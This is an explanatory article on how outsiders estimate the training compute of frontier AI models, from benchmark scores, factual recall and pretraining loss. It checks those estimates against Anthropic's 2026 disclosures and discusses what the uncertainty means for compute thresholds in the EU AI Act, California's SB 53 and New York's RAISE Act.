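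Reasoning models also score higher when they write more before answering, which uses more compute during the test but doesn't change training compute. A developer can therefore publish several scores for one model, and each would give a different estimate of its training compute. The reference and target models should at least be tested under similar conditions, which is difficult when the scores come from many sources.

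Developers also train for particular skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Estimates based on programming scores would therefore be too high for Claude's compute and too low for Gemini's. Averaging over many benchmarks helps, as long as the collection isn't weighted towards the skills that developers are working to improve.

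Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that several measures of capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but an index based on the benchmark WeirdML V2 stayed on its earlier trend. In WeirdML V2, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, WeirdML V2 scores may follow pretraining compute more closely than scores on most other benchmarks do, though nobody seems to have checked.

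A cruder problem is contamination, which occurs when test questions get into the training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for it by comparing models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics test released in February 2025, with their scores on an older mathematics test. Models released after AIME 2025 could have trained on its questions, so contamination should make them do better on it than their scores on the older test predict. Across 90 results, they did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A large effect on this test is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

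### Arguing in a circle

Epoch AI warns against using compute figures inferred from benchmarks to study how benchmarks relate to compute. It labels these figures in its database so that researchers can filter them out.

Suppose a new model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its methods are three times as efficient as the reference models'. Inferring its compute from its scores gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a researcher plots the scores against that figure, the model falls exactly on the old curve and seems to show no improvement in methods. When half of the new models in a study have compute inferred this way, a true threefold gain appears as an average gain of only about 1.7 times. Anyone who uses that average to correct the next estimate will correct too little.

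The same goes for adding models whose compute was inferred to the reference set. They add no new information about compute, but they make the curve look better supported than it is.

### Model size from factual recall

A model's factual knowledge can also indicate its size. A model can't derive an isolated fact, such as the birthplace of a minor politician, from general principles, so it has to store the fact in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this to estimate parameter count from factual recall. It calibrates the relationship on 89 open-weight models, whose sizes are public. The prediction intervals for an individual model are wide.

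The results on MMLU-Pro support the basic idea. Small models have nearly caught up with large ones in mathematics, but Zhang and colleagues found that larger models keep a clear advantage in knowledge.

Training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as the model's size, so even a perfect size estimate wouldn't determine it. By the usual rule, training a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20 trillion. If the size is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the number of tokens by a factor of 5, and the two errors are independent, compute is uncertain by a factor of about 7.

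In a mixture-of-experts model, any expert can store facts, so recall probably reflects the total number of parameters, but the rule for estimating compute uses only the active ones.

### Nearly equal loss, unequal capability

Pretraining loss seems a more promising clue than benchmark scores because, as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and scaling laws relate it directly to compute. Leading developers almost never published it until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed the measure as a shared basis for safety standards. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve two weeks later.

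OpenAI's figures are for log-perplexity, another name for this kind of loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how to calculate it by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 40 percent for the correct token.

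Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The losses of the first three models differ by at most about 0.002, yet their scores span 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. A shared starting point would explain the nearly equal losses. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that OpenAI made most of its models by modifying a few base models.

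GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Ranking these models' pretraining compute by capability would probably put GPT-4.5 below o1 and o3, even though its lower loss is evidence that it used more. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Loss and capability can diverge even further over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, must then have come from training after pretraining. In principle, a capable model can even have a terrible loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a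 model that never produces the letter Z. Its log-perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing that letter, but it could still do almost any job.

The published curves don't show compute either. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without those FLOP figures, outsiders can't fit a scaling law relating loss to compute. They can't use another developer's law, because loss depends on the test text, and OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code. Anthropic measured its models on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Pachocki also lists the unknown loss floor as a difficulty, and a small error in the floor can change a compute estimate severalfold.

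Comparisons between OpenAI's own models may also be flawed. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens held 10 percent more text on average, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a 10 percent higher loss per token. GPT-4's loss would rise from 0.91 to 1.00, which is higher than GPT-3.5's.

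The most recent part of the curve is the hardest to translate into compute. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More compute, better methods and better data would all make loss fall faster, and the chart doesn't separate their effects. Anthropic says its recent models took less compute than outsiders had assumed, so a steep fall in loss is weak evidence of a steep rise in compute.

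## Records: outside estimates compared with developers' own figures

The best check on an outside estimate is the developer's own figure. Developers of leading models rarely publish one, so only a few comparisons are possible, and in most of them the developer gives an upper limit instead of a specific figure.

### How accurate the estimates are meant to be

Epoch AI's database is the main public record of training compute. It lists 1,102 models as notable, a category that includes record-setting and popular systems, according to a December 2026 note by the statistics website Our World in Data. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

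Most of the figures are Epoch AI's own estimates. Each record carries one of the three confidence labels, and the label depends mainly on how good the inputs are, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a set of charts based on the database:

| Label | 90% band | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× either way | Specific technical details from a reliable source | A technical paper gives the number of chips and days |
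| Likely | 10× either way | The same methods with less reliable inputs | A detailed leak, or an engineer's remark on a podcast |
| Speculative | 31× either way | A best guess | The compute of other models with similar capabilities |

Epoch AI's example of a "Confident" case is a developer that reports training on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. In BF16 at peak speed, those chips would perform 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, which Epoch AI considers typical, the run took 3.5 to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer used FP8 and reached 44 percent of the higher peak, as NVIDIA did in its test of Llama 3.1 405B, the total is 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A margin of a factor of 3 in either direction covers this difference.

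An error of a factor of 31 equals more than two years of growth in the compute used to train notable models, which has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Some errors should be even larger, because one in ten "Speculative" values should fall outside the band even if Epoch AI has judged its own uncertainty perfectly.

Each record's confidence label describes the least certain of up to three numbers: training compute, parameters and dataset size. A record can therefore be "Speculative" because Epoch AI guessed the parameter count, even if the developer reported the compute exactly.

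### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that some of the models took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

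Anthropic didn't give figures for individual models, name the ones under the limit, or publish its accounting method. McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

The size of the overestimates is hard to determine because few public estimates exist for the same models. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Claude Opus 4 (5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP), but the statement doesn't cover these models, which date from 2024 and 2025. No Claude model is among the seven models with the highest estimates in the database.

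Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training on LessWrong, originally guessed that the Claude Opus 4.x models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but now thinks that versions 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10²⁶. Strictly, the disclosure covers only the versions after Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. If Nesov's revised figure is right, the original estimate was at least three times too high. If "considerably less" means 3 × 10²⁵, it was ten times too high.

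Anthropic had corrected an outsider once before. In February 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 in a blog post as the first of a generation of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He updated the post after Anthropic told him that Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger.

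The two parts of that correction are consistent with each other. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its BF16 peak, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. Epoch AI uses this kind of calculation when it knows only a model's cost.

Both corrections lowered the outside figure, but they come from one company, so they are weak evidence about estimates for OpenAI or Google. McCandlish says Anthropic can't see other developers' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, estimates of Claude's compute that use other developers' models as references will tend to be too high, and the errors for different Claude models will all be in the same direction.

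A company might want its compute to look small, either to seem efficient or to avoid regulation. The second motive is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's proposal to lower the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

### Taking apart an estimate for Claude Opus

Nesov responded to the disclosure by going back over the assumptions behind the 3 × 10²⁶ figure. This makes it unusually easy to see where an error of this size can come from. The token counts and totals in this table follow from Nesov's other numbers:

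| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Computing power, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilization when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The totals come from the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token. When the number of tokens is a fixed multiple of the model's size, the rule becomes

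training compute = 6 × tokens per parameter × (active parameters)²

Halving the tokens per parameter halves the estimated compute. Reducing the model from 650 to 450 billion active parameters lowers it by another factor of 2.1, because compute scales with the square of model size when tokens per parameter are fixed. Together, these modest changes lower the estimate by a factor of 4.2.

A calculation from the hardware gives the same result. At 40 percent utilization, 50,000 H100s running in FP8 would take 88 days to perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Half as many chips running in BF16, which has half the peak speed, would perform 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. Nesov had assumed FP8 because NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin, runs it 4.4 times as fast as BF16, compared with twice as fast on older chips.

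The utilization in the table has nothing to do with the speed of training. Nesov had also checked the model's size against the profit margin that Anthropic probably earns by selling access to it. A smaller model takes less computation per token, so at the same price the margin would come out too high unless the chips serve users less efficiently than Nesov had thought. Keeping 120 tokens per parameter and cutting compute to a quarter would halve the model to 325 billion active parameters, and the margin would then make sense only at a utilization of about 30 percent. Nesov found a compromise at 40 percent, with a somewhat larger model and fewer tokens per parameter. (The ratio of 60 is a guess at the best balance for a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token.)

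The new numbers are plausible, but Nesov chose them to fit the disclosure, so their agreement with it isn't evidence for them. The disclosed upper limit can rule out the original combination, but it doesn't show which assumption was wrong, because many other combinations also fit. For example, a model with 370 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter would take just under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as would one with 650 billion active parameters and 39 tokens per parameter.

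The error also affected a forecast. Nesov had expected Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, to take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8. The new guess is 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in BF16, lower by the same factor of four. Someone who saw the two original estimates together might have thought that each supported the other, but both contained the same error.

On Epoch AI's scale, an error of this size would be too large for a "Confident" record but well within the range for a "Likely" one. That is a reasonable result for a model whose developer had disclosed neither its size nor its data.

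### What goes into the total

Some of the gap between two figures for the same model may come from what each person counted. Suppose a developer spends the following amounts on a model:

| Included in the total | Compute added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 8.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
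| Failed and trial runs | 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

All four totals are correct, but each measures something slightly different, and the largest is 1.8 times the smallest. The European Commission's rules give the third total because they include synthetic data and exclude failed experiments.

Counting failed and trial runs can change which of two models took more compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

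The gap between a single run and a company's computing budget is larger still. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost 1.4 percent of that. Much of the rest presumably pays for serving customers, but the comparison shows that the size of one run is a poor guide to the developer's total computing resources.

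Totals also depend on whether they include the compute of a reused base model. Epoch AI includes it. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep training existing base models and release new versions along the way. If a base model took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its successor's own training run took 4 × 10²⁵, Epoch AI's method gives the successor a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP as applying to a single training run. If Anthropic counts that way, some models under the limit could exceed it once the compute of their base models is included.

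Distillation raises the same question about the teacher model. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the base model of the larger Mythos 5. Anthropic hasn't said whether it would count any of the larger model's compute in such a case.

People also disagree about whether training compute includes fine-tuning. Epoch AI says in its documentation that it records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, but the description that Our World in Data reproduces defines the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning. Including fine-tuning hardly changes the total for older models, where it was a small final step, but at least doubles it if "fine-tuning" covers reinforcement learning that takes as much compute as pretraining.

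Epoch AI doesn't adjust for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. This is simple and consistent, but a developer that switches from BF16 to FP8 can double its FLOP without using more chips or time. Nesov's original figure was in FP8, and Anthropic didn't say which format its figure refers to.

### Thresholds and margins of error

These details matter most when a law imposes duties based on total training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, if its cumulative training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission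 can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The text doesn't mention synthetic data, so a court could read the definition as including or excluding it. The hypothetical developer in the last table would be at 1.05 × 10²⁶ with synthetic data and 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, without it. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's 30 percent margin, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

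The Commission accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the architecture, and near the threshold two acceptable estimates can fall on opposite sides. Suppose a company trains an ordinary transformer with 100 billion parameters on 16.5 trillion tokens, and the run takes 6.5 million H100-hours in BF16. There are several ways to estimate the total:

- From the hardware, assuming 40 percent utilization: 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
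- From the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token: 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- From a full count that includes attention, for a model with a width of 12,288 and a context of 8,192 tokens: 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware estimate is 11 percent below the full count, and the rule's estimate is 5 percent below it. Both are within the 30 percent margin, but a company that used either would conclude that it was under the threshold when it was over. The margin sets how accurate an estimate must be and doesn't move the threshold, so a careful company would notify the Commission whichever of the three figures it used.

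For outsiders, the uncertain zone is much wider. The next table gives the range of estimates for which the stated margin includes the threshold:

| Accuracy of the estimate | Uncertain zone around 10²⁵ FLOP | Uncertain zone around 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 percent | 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| "Confident" | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| "Likely" | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
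| "Speculative" | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

Even the database's highest estimate, 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra, would be in the uncertain zone around 10²⁶ if its label were "Likely".

An estimate inside the zone is still informative. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ means a 95 percent chance that the true figure is above 10²⁶ for a "Confident" record, 78 percent for a "Likely" one and 70 percent for a "Speculative" one. These percentages assume that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, which now looks doubtful for Claude models. Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4.x would have put those models above California's threshold, but the revised figure puts them below it.

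The law depends on the true total, which the developer can calculate from its own records. An outside estimate is useful mainly for deciding which developers to question. Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to check a developer's answer, such as comparing its hardware-based figure with its architecture-based one, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing the two figures would catch many honest mistakes, but not a training run missing from both.

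Even developers' own estimates are somewhat uncertain before training begins. Erben and colleagues suggest that a company should notify regulators when it commits resources to pretraining. At that point the company knows the planned model size and amount of data, but perhaps not how much reinforcement learning will follow. If pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reinforcement learning adds 10 to 200 percent, the range Epoch AI gives for GPT-5, the total will be between 9.9 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

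### Should rules depend on training compute?

Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds as the best proxy available before a model's release, though they acknowledge it is imperfect. Cloud companies could help verify a developer's figure without seeing trade secrets. High compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly spares small companies and universities.

One proposal is for regulators to use thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and to update the thresholds regularly. A fixed threshold would soon cover too many models. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. Extrapolating from the trend, it expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

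Anthropic's disclosure points to the opposite problem, that a threshold can miss frontier models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. McCandlish says an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has already fallen outside the rules because they rely on the 10²⁶ threshold alone. He wants regulators to also consider a model's capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research.

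Anthropic supported SB 53 and its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold would help, but perhaps not for long. If methods become six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because of reasoning models. Developers also update their models so often that it is hard to say when one model ends and the next begins. Erben and colleagues add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

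International agreements could be at greater risk than national laws. backslashN describes Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their training methods and inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter adds that secret projects would also be easier, so a pause under the plan couldn't last as long.

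Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. In Nesov's example, Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and newer methods are about three times as efficient. Building an equally strong model would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. The reply is fair for now, but it relies on a guess about Fable's compute, and the same kind of guess had just turned out to be about four times too high for Opus.

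Developers know their own compute totals, so the uncertainty of outside estimates is a weaker objection to thresholds than the changing link between compute and capability. That uncertainty is, however, a strong argument for making developers publish their totals. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) point out in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies already have the numbers and could release them immediately. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue important enough to justify disclosure in this case.

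Ritchie and colleagues mainly want to know how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. The supply of chips, factories and electricity limits the growth of compute, but better methods face no such physical limits and could arrive with little warning. Overestimating compute hides progress in methods. If researchers believe a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it took 7.3 × 10²⁵, they will underestimate the efficiency of its training methods by a factor of about four.
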